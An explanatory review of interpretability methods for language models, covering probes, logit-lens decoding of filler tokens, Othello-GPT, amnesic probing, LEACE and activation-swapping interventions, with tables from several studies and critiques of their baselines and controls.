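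*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) proposes an encoding probe for strongly correlated properties, such as a word's identity and its part of speech. The probe predicts the hidden state from a set of known features, rather than the features from the hidden state.

Researchers fit a linear regression that predicts the hidden states from all the features together, and measure the share of variance it fails to explain, $1 - R^2$. Then they remove one group of features, refit the regression and measure how much the unexplained share rises. If it rises when they remove the word features but not when they remove the grammatical features, the grammatical features explain nothing beyond what the words explain. In BERT and several speech models, each group explained some variance that the other did not.

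The encoding probe also puts different properties on a common scale by measuring how much of the variance in the hidden states each one explains. Ordinary probes on the speech model wav2vec2 identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but the two tasks have different numbers of classes, so these accuracies don't show which property shapes the hidden states more.

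The result still depends on how the researchers represent each property. Shen and colleagues represent words with fastText vectors, so if a vector misses something about a word, its effect may be attributed to grammar in the regression. A property can also be important to the model's output even if it accounts for very little variance.

Researchers could adapt the encoding probe to test claims about earlier input. They could predict each hidden state from the current word, its position and the previous word, then again without the previous word. Any rise in unexplained variance would reflect what the previous word contributes beyond the current word and its position.

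## Earlier values decoded when the model answers wrongly or writes filler

A probe that seems to find an earlier value in a hidden state may only be detecting the word the model is about to write. Trials where the model answers wrongly can rule this out. If a prompt sets a value to "apple" and the model answers "plum", but a probe still decodes "apple" from the hidden state, the probe can't just be reading the model's answer.

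### A value the model fails to report

In 2026, researchers ran this test on models that fail to report a value from their own prompt. Each prompt assigned a value to a key, as in KEY=[apple], and asked for the value after hundreds of filler tokens. The values came from a list of about 50 short words, such as fruits, colours and Greek letters. To provoke errors, they scattered a competing word through the filler 12 times.

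The analysis separates gating errors, in which the model's most probable next token is not one of the 50 words, from binding errors, in which the model picks the wrong word from the list. Only binding errors count towards the probe's score.

For each condition, the researchers collected 800 trials with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. They trained a linear probe on half the trials to predict the correct value from the hidden state at the point where the model answers. They then tested the probe on the binding errors in the other half. The table gives accuracies in percent. The model's own accuracy is calculated over all trials and considers only the 50 words.

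| Task | Filler tokens | Model | Probe, input vector | Probe, middle layer | Probe, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competing variables | 256 | 25.5 | 1.9 | 8.3 | 73.9 |
| Competing variables | 512 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 39.0 |
| Primacy–recency | 256 | 7.4 | 2.0 | 4.0 | 35.4 |
| Primacy–recency | 512 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 12.4 |

Uniform chance is about 2%, so the highest score, 73.9%, is 37 times chance. It comes from roughly 205 errors, which gives a standard error of about 3 points. The other three last-layer scores are 6 to 20 times chance, so luck can't explain any of the four.

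### Converting accuracy into information

The researchers used Fano's inequality to compare how much information the hidden state holds about the correct value with how much the model uses. The inequality converts each of the two accuracies into the least information a guess must contain to be right that often.

Let $V$ be the correct value, one of $K$ equally common words, and let $Y$ be a guess that is wrong with probability $e$. Someone who knows the guess could find out the correct value in two steps. The first is to learn whether the guess is right, which resolves at most

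$$H(e) = -e \log e - (1-e)\log(1-e).$$

If the guess is right, nothing remains to be learned. If it is wrong, the correct value is one of the other $K-1$ words, which leaves an uncertainty of at most $\log(K-1)$. The average uncertainty after seeing the guess is therefore

$$H(V \mid Y) \le H(e) + e\log(K-1).$$

Before the guess, the uncertainty was $\log K$. The information in the guess is the difference:

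$$I(V;Y) \ge \log K - H(e) - e\log(K-1).$$

A probe computes its guess from the hidden state, so by the data-processing inequality the hidden state contains at least as much information about the earlier value as the guess does. Information calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Guess | Error rate | $\log 50$ | $H(e)$ | $e \log 49$ | Information, at least |
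|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, on binding errors | 0.261 | 3.912 | 0.574 | 1.016 | 2.32 |
| Model, on all trials | 0.745 | 3.912 | 0.568 | 2.899 | 0.45 |

The researchers treat the probe's figure as a rough guide, not a formal bound, because they selected only error trials. The 50 words are equally common across all trials, but if the model fails more often on some words, those words will be more common among the errors, and the uncertainty before the guess will be less than $\log 50$.

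This correction is limited because binding errors make up about half the trials in this condition. A word that is correct in 2% of all trials can be correct in at most about 4% of the errors. In the extreme case, the correct answer in every error would be one of about 26 words, and the bound would fall from 2.32 to about 1.65 nats.

Subtracting 0.45 from 2.32 does not give the amount of unused information, because the two figures describe different sets of trials and both are lower bounds. A model's answers can contain much more information than their accuracy suggests. If a model always answered with the word that follows the correct one on the list, its accuracy would be zero, but its answers would identify the correct value every time.

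### What else could produce 73.9%

Besides uniform chance, the researchers compared the last-layer probe with probes on the input vector and the middle layer. The input vector is a weak comparison because the prompts presumably all end with the same opening bracket, so the vector at that point contains no information about the value. A probe with a constant input can learn only label frequencies, though, so the input-vector probe's score does show that those frequencies give a probe no advantage.

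With 256 filler tokens, probe accuracy rises from 8.3% at the middle layer to 73.9% at the last layer, so the value becomes linearly decodable at this position only in the upper half of the network. Random mixing seems unlikely to produce such a late jump, although running the same probe on random blocks would test this directly.

One remaining explanation is that the hidden state records which words were in the prompt, but not which key each word belonged to. The competing word appears at least 12 times and the correct one far less often, so a probe could find the correct word by learning to pick the one with the weaker signal, without any record of the assignment. A control could include another word as often as the correct value, without making it the answer, and train a probe to name it. If this probe also scored 74%, the original result would show memory for words but not for assignments.

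The correct value may also be visible in the model's output. The model computes its next-token scores from the same last-layer state, and the correct word could often be a close second. In another run with 256 filler tokens, the correct word scored on average 1.02 below the best wrong candidate, a gap that makes it about 36% as probable. That average includes trials the model got right, so the average gap on errors must be wider. With 512 filler tokens, the average gap was 5.75, which makes the correct word about 0.3% as probable, but it could still have ranked second out of 50.

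The relevant baseline is therefore how often the correct word ranks second in the output scores on binding errors. If it did so 74% of the time, the probe would add nothing to what the output scores already show. It would also be misleading to say the model ignored the value, since the correct word would usually have had the second-highest score.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) uses an output baseline for the related task of predicting whether a model's answer is wrong. On multiple-choice questions, adding hidden states to the baseline raised the AUROC by 0.029 for a Qwen model and 0.060 for a Llama model. On a second task, where the baseline was already close to the maximum, the gains were 0.002 and 0.004. Hidden states added information in all four cases, but much less than a comparison with chance would suggest.

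The binding study also tested repeating the correct assignment every 128 tokens. With 1,024 filler tokens, this raised Qwen's accuracy on competing variables from 0% to 99.8%. Qwen can evidently report the value when it appears nearby. But the repetition puts the answer back into the prompt, so the improvement doesn't show that the value was in the hidden state before.

Intervention experiments need their own chance baseline. *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) inserted hidden states from chains of thought into a model's computation. For almost every question, at least one insertion produced the right answer, even if the original chain had ended in a wrong one. When the researchers replaced the successful states with random vectors of the same size, 20.7% of the insertions still worked. With many attempts per question, some would therefore succeed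 by chance, although the rate is probably lower at positions that weren't chosen because an insertion had already worked there.

### Wrong sums

In the binding task, the correct answer is a word from the prompt. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, studied errors on answers the model has to compute. They gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as "327+471" and trained probes to predict the first digit of the correct total from the hidden state at the equals sign. The model had answered half of the sums wrongly. In the last layers, three of the four kinds of probe were right on over 90% of all the sums, so they must have been right on at least 80% of those the model got wrong.

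A probe could get the total by decoding the two numbers and adding them itself. Sun and colleagues tested this possibility at layer 5, where probes could identify each digit of the two numbers with 88 to 100% accuracy. Probes for the total did well only in much deeper layers. If they were doing the addition, they should have succeeded as soon as the digits were available. The researchers cautiously concluded that the probes refine partial and noisy information about the result already in the hidden state.

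The late rise is good evidence that the deeper layers make the total easier to decode, but those layers might only rearrange the digits into a form that a probe can add more easily. Finding the first digit of a total also takes little arithmetic. For random numbers, adding the two first digits gives the right answer about half the time, and including the second digits raises this to about 95%. A probe trained on the digits themselves, with the same number of examples, would show how much of this arithmetic a probe can learn.

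### Values at filler tokens

Some models answer hard questions better if they write meaningless tokens first. Kimi K2.5 solved 31% of a set of equation problems when it had to answer immediately and 46% with filler such as dots or counting before the answer. A second group of researchers, also in 2026, studied whether the hidden states at filler tokens contain the intermediate steps, using two large models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, and four kinds of question.

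- One fact: "What is the atomic number of silicon plus 62?" The value to find is 14.
- Two facts: add the atomic numbers of two named elements. The decoder has to find both numbers.
- Letters: give a letter from the name of a capital city or of the element with a certain atomic number. The value to find is the name.
- Equations: work through a chain of definitions with made-up variable names. The value to find is in the middle of the chain.

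The researchers used the logit lens instead of training a probe. The logit lens multiplies a hidden state by the model's output matrix, as if the state came from the last layer, to give every token in the vocabulary a probability. They applied it to all the filler positions in the upper half of the network. They then subtracted each token's average probability over all questions, which removes tokens that are always prominent. Finally, they added up the results and kept the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each question.

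Direct matching checks whether the value is among the top two tokens of the right type, such as numbers. The other method gives all 50 tokens and their scores to a second language model, the judge, and asks what the first model was thinking about. The judge does not see the question or the answer, and is counted as correct if the value is among its first two guesses. For two facts, both numbers must be in the top two. The table gives percent accuracy on questions the first model answered correctly, with two Claude models as judges.

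| Task | Model | Direct matching | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | DeepSeek V3 | 84.8 | 89.3 | 94.3 |
| Two facts | DeepSeek V3 | 35.2 | 51.1 | 82.3 |
| Two facts | Kimi K2 | 74.1 | 75.7 | 90.0 |
| Letters | DeepSeek V3 | 66.9 | 85.9 | 92.7 |
| Letters | Kimi K2 | 62.4 | 83.9 | 90.2 |
| Equations | DeepSeek V3 | 82.1 | 82.6 | 82.6 |

An input-only baseline would not be much use here, because each question fully determines its intermediate values and a capable model could name nearly all of them from the question alone. Direct matching is still convincing because the logit lens has no trained parameters of its own, so it can't memorise labels, look up an atomic number or solve an equation. If "14" ranks first for the silicon question, the model itself must have put that number into the hidden states.

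### What the judge contributes

A judge might use its own knowledge to guess well without the decoded tokens. For instance, its instructions include the fact that the first model was thinking of two numbers, and some numbers may be better guesses than others. To test this, the researchers gave the judge the 50 tokens from a different question of the same kind, but compared its guesses with the values for the original question. A judge that relied on the instructions or on common answers would do equally well with the wrong tokens.

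For DeepSeek V3 with ten dots, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 1.1% on one fact, from 82.4% to zero on two facts, and from 86.2% to 0.5% on capital cities. The judge therefore depends on the tokens from the particular question.

But shuffling replaces everything on the list, including any clues from which the judge could infer a value that isn't there. In the two-fact task, the question names both elements. If "boron" carries over into the filler states, a judge that can match elements to their atomic numbers can answer "5" even if the first model never retrieved that number. This judge would also fail on shuffled lists, because they name other elements.

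Two further controls distinguish between these possibilities. Sonnet's accuracy on two facts fell to 36.4% for DeepSeek V3 and 73.1% for Kimi K2, about the same as direct matching, when only the numbers were left on the list. It scored 39.2% for DeepSeek V3 and 28.2% for Kimi K2 when the words were kept and the two correct numbers were replaced with random ones.

The researchers' inference that the judge, Sonnet, selects numbers from the list rather than generating them is only partly true for DeepSeek V3. After the researchers removed both numbers from the list, Sonnet still named them in 39.2% of cases, more than the 35.2% that direct matching found on the full list. In those cases it must have worked them out from the remaining words. The judge's 82.3% therefore partly reflects Sonnet's own knowledge of chemistry, not only the numbers DeepSeek retrieved.

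Decoders that receive the hidden states directly have the same problem. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested two methods that insert hidden states into a second language model and ask it questions about them. On a set of factual questions, the better method scored 64% with Llama 3's hidden states, and Llama 3 scored the same when it received only the text.

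To test whether the answers came from the model under study or from the decoder, Li and colleagues wrote biographies of invented people. When only the model under study had learned these biographies, both methods scored zero. When only the decoder had learned them, it answered correctly 12 to 50% of the time, depending on the method and the question, although the hidden states could not have contained those facts. Some of these correct answers were probably guesses, since each question had at most ten possible answers.

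### Copied, retrieved and computed values

A number decoded at a filler token may come from the question, the model's memory or a calculation. In the one-fact task, 62 is in the question and 14 is not, so finding 62 would show only that the model had copied part of its input. The model does sometimes copy numbers from the question. When the retrieved fact was not among the top two numbers, the number from the question scored highest in 39 to 69% of cases, depending on the filler. The 84.8% figure for direct matching counts only the retrieved fact.

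The equations are the clearest test of calculation, because the model has no facts to retrieve and the variable names contain no clues for the judge. In one example, a variable is 50, the next is twice that minus 21, and the model must compute twice the result minus 29. The table shows how often direct matching finds each step among the top two or top five numbers for DeepSeek V3.

| Step | Example | Source | Top two | Top five |
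|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 50 | in the question | 2 | 22 |
| First product | 100 | computed | 11 | 42 |
| Middle value | 79 | computed | 82 | 95 |
| Second product | 158 | computed | 61 | 86 |
| Answer | 129 | computed | 22 | 65 |

The starting value is the hardest to find in the filler states, although it should be the easiest if those states mainly preserved numbers from the question. The middle value is in the top five 95% of the time, compared with about 1% when the researchers shuffled the lists. The starting value may still be in the hidden states, because the logit lens detects only information in a format close to the model's output. A trained probe might find it easily.

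The decoded values also appear to affect the model's answer, since swapping the filler tokens' stored keys and values between questions shifted its output towards the other question's answer.

When the model answers wrongly, the same method can suggest which step failed. On two-fact questions with ten dots, direct matching found both numbers in 55.4% of DeepSeek V3's wrong answers and 34.0% of its correct ones. The total was among the top two numbers in 2.0% of wrong answers and 21.7% of correct ones. When it answered wrongly, the model had usually retrieved the facts but not added them. A missing total leaves both of the top two places open to the facts, so their higher score on errors doesn't mean that they were encoded more strongly.

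For questions about capital cities, by contrast, direct matching found the city less often when the models answered wrongly. The rate fell from 58.3% for correct answers to 47.9% for wrong ones in DeepSeek V3, and from 57.5% to 41.6% in Kimi K2. In some of these cases the model probably never retrieved the city's name, so the filler states contained no correct value for it to use.

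## Tracking brackets and other states: is the decoded information used?

A probe can find the right value in a hidden state even when the model gives the wrong answer, so a model doesn't use everything that a probe can decode. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) reached the same conclusion in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* by training models on a task for which the probed property was useless.

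### A property the task cannot use

Ravichander and colleagues used a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They built three control datasets from a large public collection of such pairs. The main verbs were always in the past tense in one dataset, the subject was always singular in another, and the direct object was always singular in the third. A property that never varies can't help a model choose between answers. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large samples in which the property varied.

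The probe had one hidden layer. The words that reveal the property differed between its training and test sentences, so it could not memorise them. The table gives the probe's accuracy in percent on a recurrent network's last hidden state, where chance was 50%.

| Property | Pretrained word vectors, varied / constant | Vectors trained from scratch, varied / constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80.4 / 78.4 | 63.9 / 62.9 |
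| Subject number | 81.5 / 78.9 | 69.1 / 68.8 |
| Object number | 72.7 / 72.8 | 63.9 / 62.0 |

Holding the property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by less than 3 points. Much of the accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors, but accuracy stayed well above 50% without them. The control datasets were imperfect because the automatic method for identifying tense and number agreed with existing labels on only 88 to 89% of sentences.

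An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a model to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and they inserted a "c" later in a random half of the strings. The "c" was irrelevant to the task, yet a probe could detect it considerably above chance. They concluded that models learn to encode properties incidentally. But untrained recurrent networks also retain their recent input, so the trained network may have kept the "c" without learning to encode it. Either way, the probe's success doesn't show that the model needed the letter.

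### Storing the moves or computing the state

It is harder to tell whether a model uses the decoded information when that information depends on the whole input, as the position in a board game does. The hidden state may contain only a record of the moves, from which the probe itself computes the position.

Parity is a simple example. A string of bits has odd parity if it contains an odd number of ones, so 101 is even and 111 is odd. Suppose a hidden state stores only three bits, each in its own coordinate. A linear probe can still classify six of the eight strings correctly by predicting "odd" whenever the first two bits add up to more than the third. Its accuracy is 75%, compared with 50% by chance, although the model has not computed the parity.

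A probe with three hidden units can get all eight right. If $s$ is the number of ones, the probe can compute

$$s - 2\max(0, s-1) + 2\max(0, s-2),$$

which equals 0, 1, 0 and 1 for $s = 0, 1, 2$ and 3. Perfect accuracy is therefore compatible with a model that only remembers the bits.

### Othello-GPT

The best-known claim about state tracking comes from *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves, without giving it the rules or the board. The model's most probable next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained copy.

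They then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" would give an error rate of 47%. The table gives the probes' lowest error rate across the eight layers, in percent.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7 | 20.4 |
| Non-linear | 25.4 | 1.7 |

The untrained network helps test whether the non-linear probe computes the board itself from a record of the moves. If it does, it should also do well on the untrained network, provided that network stores the moves in an equally readable form. It barely improved on the linear probe there. However, training may have produced a clearer record of the moves rather than a representation of the board.

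The non-linear probe did some computation of its own. A linear probe can decode the "mine" and "theirs" labels used in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023). To convert these labels into black and white, a probe has to combine them with whose turn it is, which is the same kind of problem as computing the parity of two bits.

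Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used the board it seemed to encode.

1. They chose a square and a new state for it, for example changing E6 from white to black.
2. They took the hidden state at the last move after the fourth layer and adjusted it by gradient descent until the probe reported the new board.
3. They ran the next layer and repeated the adjustment, up to the last layer. This was necessary because attention keeps bringing in information from earlier positions, which they had not changed.
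4. They compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the new board, counting both illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed.

The intervention reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12 on 1,000 positions that can occur in a game, and from 2.59 to 0.06 on 1,000 positions that no legal sequence of moves can reach. The second result is especially convincing because the intervention can't have worked there by replacing one record of legal moves with another.

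### Changing what the commands mean

In *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, Jin and Rinard (2023) tested more directly whether the model or the probe interprets the programs. They trained a transformer to write short programs that move a robot around a grid. The prompt showed five starting grids and the five grids the program should produce, but the training text never showed the grids in between. As the model wrote each command, probes predicted the robot's position, its direction and whether it faced an obstacle.

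The rival explanation is that the hidden states record the commands and the probe learns what they do. Random labels can't test this because they don't depend on the commands, so a probe that interprets commands would fail on them too. Jin and Rinard kept the hidden states and changed the meaning of the commands. In the "flip" version, "turn left" and "turn right" swap meanings. In the "adversarial" version, every command gets a new meaning; for example, "turn right" moves the robot forward. They trained new probes to predict where the robot would have been under the new meanings. If the hidden states contain only the commands, the new probes should do as well as the original ones.

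The table shows the scores for the robot's current state, each of which is the geometric mean of the three accuracies in percent.

| Probe | Original meanings | Flip | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2 | 57.3 | 53.1 |
| One hidden layer | 79.1 | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3 | 80.6 | 76.1 |

The original meanings gave the highest score with every probe, which is evidence against the rival explanation. But their lead over each altered version was smallest with the probe that had two hidden layers, so a probe that powerful can do much of the interpreting itself or translate from one set of meanings to another.

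Two features of the design could also produce a gap. Only three of the five original commands move or turn the robot, but all five do in the adversarial version, so the robot is harder to follow there. The prompt also shows where a correct program leaves the robot, but only under the original meanings. A probe could use this clue to predict the original states, and the clue would become more useful as the model learned to write correct programs. Training the same probes directly on the grids and commands would show how much of the gap these differences explain.

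### Removing a property

Researchers can test whether a model needs a property by removing it from the hidden states. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*.

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the hidden states.
2. Remove each hidden state's component along the probe's direction. If $w$ is a vector of length one in that direction, the new state is $h' = h - (w \cdot h)\,w$.
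3. Train a new probe on the altered states, remove its direction as well, and continue until no linear probe clearly beats the majority baseline.
4. Pass the altered states to the rest of the model and measure how much its predictions change.
5. Repeat the test with the same number of random directions, since removing any large part of a hidden state can do damage.

Removing a property that a probe decodes accurately can have little effect on a model's predictions. A probe identified with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with a majority baseline of 59%, but removing this property left BERT's word predictions about as accurate as before. Across six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was about 0.09.

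Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that the random control is essential. They also tried two methods that remove far fewer directions. For each class, mean projection removes the direction from the average state of the other classes to the average state of that class. LEACE removes all linearly decodable information about the property while changing the states as little as possible. BERT's accuracy was 94.1% before any removal. The table shows its accuracy in percent after removing the property and after removing the same number of random directions.

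| Method | Grammatical links | Detailed parts of speech | Broad parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated probes, Elazar and colleagues | 7.1 / 12.3 | 12.3 / 56.5 | 61.9 / 89.7 |
| Repeated probes, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues | 8.7 / 4.7 | 14.6 / 4.9 | 73.0 / 90.2 |
| Mean projection | 79.5 / 94.0 | 65.4 / 93.9 | 86.9 / 94.1 |
| LEACE | 86.8 / 93.7 | 71.0 / 94.0 | 90.2 / 94.0 |

For detailed parts of speech, the repeated-probe method in the new experiment removed 765 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional hidden states, and accuracy fell to 14.6%. Removing 765 random directions lowered accuracy even more, so this drop is not evidence that BERT uses information about parts of speech. Mean projection removed only 45 directions and lowered accuracy by 29 points, while removing 45 random directions made almost no difference. This result is much better evidence that BERT's word predictions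 depend on information about parts of speech.

### Swapping in a state from another input

Removing information shows whether a model can do without it, and swapping in different information shows whether the answer changes as expected. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", which a model should continue with "he".

1. Run the model on the same sentence with "queen" and store the hidden state at that word.
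2. Run it on the sentence with "king" and replace the hidden state at the same layer and position with the stored one.
3. Let the model continue, and check whether it now prefers "she".

Swapping the whole state transfers everything it contains about the word. To test only one property, a researcher swaps only the component along the directions that encode it:

$$h' = h + P\,(h_{\text{source}} - h),$$

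where $P$ projects a vector onto those directions.

*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) applies linear probes to the hidden states of a transformer trained to solve Sudoku puzzles. The probes detected with perfect accuracy whether a digit was present in each row, column and 3×3 box, but identified the digit in a given cell only 80% of the time. The row probes were probably not just adding up a linear record of the nine cells, because with such a record the cell probes should have been perfect too.

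For each of 300 boards, Kniazev and Fijalkow swapped in the three components from the next step, which indicate that the digit the model was about to place is already in its row, column and box. The model's top prediction changed in 99% of cases. Damage to the hidden state could also change the prediction, so the stronger evidence is that the new prediction was a valid placement on the original board in 73 to 76% of cases when they swapped at layers 3 and 4. Swapping components along random directions would show how much of the effect was specific to these three.

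### What a bracket model needs

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, compared several kinds of intervention on small transformers trained to predict the next bracket in sequences such as ([{}]). They studied three quantities:

- depth, the number of brackets still open, which is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this example;
- distance, how far apart two brackets are in the tree formed by the nesting;
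- the top of the stack, the most recently opened bracket that is still open, which determines which bracket can close next.

The transformers had two layers with one attention head each. The researchers used linear probes to read depth and distance from the final layer's hidden states. They read the top of the stack from the attention weights, without training a probe. The table shows the correlation between predicted and true values for depth and distance, and the attention weight for the top of the stack. The last two columns show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on closing brackets at least ten positions after their partner.

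| Quantity | Read-out | Intervention | Change | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 0.67 | remove the probe's direction | 0 | – |
| Distance | 0.35 | remove two probe directions | 0 | −19.7 |
| Top of the stack | at least 0.98 (0.013 if spread evenly) | block attention to that bracket | −96.7 | −1.4 |

Sharma and colleagues concluded that depth and distance were decodable but had little effect on the predictions, which depended on attention to the matching bracket. The evidence about attention is very strong, but the comparison with depth and distance is less clear because the interventions differed. A linear probe could also identify the top of the stack from the hidden states with 100% accuracy, but removing the direction the probe used had a much smaller effect than blocking attention.

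Where the intervention takes place also matters. The probes read the final layer, and if the removal happened there too, it came after the attention step that locates the matching bracket. When the researchers instead removed probe-aligned directions from the queries and keys that determine the attention weights, the weight on the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They concluded that these directions help influence where the model attends.

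The accuracy measure may also miss a use of depth, because it counts only whether the model closes a bracket with the right type. In the training data, a sequence can end only at depth zero, and at the maximum depth the next token must be a closing bracket. A model might use depth for those predictions without affecting this measure.

The researchers also changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model gave the wrong closing bracket, then swapped in hidden states from the original run at the position of the prediction. Swaps before the second layer's attention step had no effect, while swaps after it always restored the right answer. The perfect recovery was inevitable because the rest of the computation at that position depends only on the restored state. The failure of the earlier swaps is more informative because it shows that the model had not yet retrieved the bracket's type.

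### Refitting the probe

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows why removing one direction does not test whether a model needs a property. If a new probe trained on the altered states still succeeds, the intervention has not removed the information.

Suppose a hidden state stores the same value twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe reads the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can read $y$ from the second. If the model reads only the first coordinate, its accuracy drops sharply even though the state still contains $y$. If it reads only the second, its accuracy doesn't change, even though the model depends entirely on $y$. The size of the effect therefore doesn't show whether the model needs the value.

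Jiang tested this on four-layer transformers and other networks trained to report a running state at every position. The states were parity, bracket depth, and the arrangement of three objects after a series of rearrangements (the S3 task). When Jiang removed one direction from the hidden states and refitted the probe, its accuracy stayed within 0.02 of the original in 58 of 60 cases. On bracket depth, a model lost close to a third of its accuracy after one direction was removed, but the depth was no harder to decode.

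To check that the probes were not just relying on typical label sequences, Jiang also relabeled each input with the complete state sequence of another input. This preserves how common each state is at each position, which an ordinary shuffle does not. The control probes scored about 50% for parity, 24% for depth and 18% for S3, which is what position alone would predict, while the real probes reached 94 to 100%. The control rules out position as the explanation for the real probes' accuracy, but it can't show whether the model or the probe computes the state, because the shuffled labels don't follow from the input.

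Depth is especially easy for a linear probe to compute, since it equals the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing ones. Jiang therefore also compared transformers trained to output the depth with others trained to output the type of bracket at the top of the stack. The test positions were matched so that bracket counts and the last four tokens could not be used to predict the type. After the third layer, a probe identified the type with 96% accuracy in the models trained to output it and 54% in those trained to output depth (chance was 50%). The inputs were the same, so the difference must come from what the models had learned to keep. The difference did not appear in models with 1.4 billion parameters.

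Jiang then repeatedly removed directions from the 128-dimensional hidden states, as in amnesic probing, and compared the effect with that of removing random directions. The table shows what percentage of their original advantage over uniform chance the transformers lost when directions were removed at the first layer where the state was easy to decode.

| Task | Layer | 32 directions, probe / random | 96 to 100 directions, probe / random |
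|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | last | 51.6 / 0.0 | 94.5 / 0.1 |
| S3 | last | 49.1 / 0.4 | 96.8 / 3.9 |
| Bracket depth | first | 82.9 / 3.8 | 93.2 / 58.6 |

Removing a single direction had lowered performance by at most 4.9% on parity and S3, so the longer procedure reverses the conclusion. But these models were trained to output the state that the probe reads, and only the output stage follows the last layer. Removing nearly all linear information about the answer at that point would likely ruin the output. The result shows that the earlier near-zero effects were misleading, but not how the model computes parity.

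The depth result is more informative because three more layers follow. The comparison at 32 directions is better than the one at 100, where random removal is also very harmful. At 32, Jiang reports a loss of 82.9%, measured against uniform chance, which is 9.1% for 11 depths. If the original model was nearly perfect, that leaves an accuracy of about 25%, while guessing from position alone gives about 24%. The model had therefore lost almost all its ability to predict depth beyond what position reveals. The gap between these baselines may also explain why the removal procedure never finished on this task, because a probe that can guess the common depths can't fall to 9.1%.

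Repeated removal can still miss information that is not linearly decodable. In one Mamba network, which is not a transformer, removing 23 directions reduced the accuracy of a new parity probe to 51%, but the network solved the task as well as before. It must have used the information in a form that a linear probe could not decode.

Redundancy in attention can also hide a model's use of information. Sharma and colleagues trained four transformers to choose a verb that agreed with its subject. Blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced three of them to chance performance. The fourth could also get the subject's number through the first layer, and failed only when the researchers blocked both routes.

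### When an intervention creates the behaviour

An intervention can also produce the expected answer in a way the model never would by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a simple example of how this can start in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose all normal hidden states lie within a circle of radius 1. Combining the first coordinate of $(1, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, 1)$ gives $(1, 1)$, which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre. They found that three common intervention methods also moved the hidden states of real models outside their normal range. This is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but it can activate parts of the network that normal inputs leave inactive. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already shown in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that swapping part of a state can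 change the output through such a dormant pathway.

In a real model, researchers don't usually know which pathway an intervention has used. Liu and Chen therefore added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt, so the models' normal answers did not change. They then trained interventions to find directions that gave the desired answer when swapped. For the three kinds of pathway that caused unusual activity in individual units, 81 to 100% of the successful swaps on the "he" or "she" task got most of their effect from the added pathways.

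Checking whether the altered state looked normal didn't reliably identify successes that depended on an added pathway. On the same task, two standard measures of distance from normal states had AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46 for detecting these successes, below the chance level of 0.5. The misleading interventions therefore tended to look more normal than the genuine ones.

Liu and Chen also developed a test that limits later units to their normal range and measures how much of an intervention's effect disappears. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual activity in individual units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a subject–verb agreement task when they prevented the search from using the direction that normally carries the information. The test is unreliable when each unit stays within its normal range and only the combination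 is unusual, so the low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia don't rule out effects that depend on such combinations.
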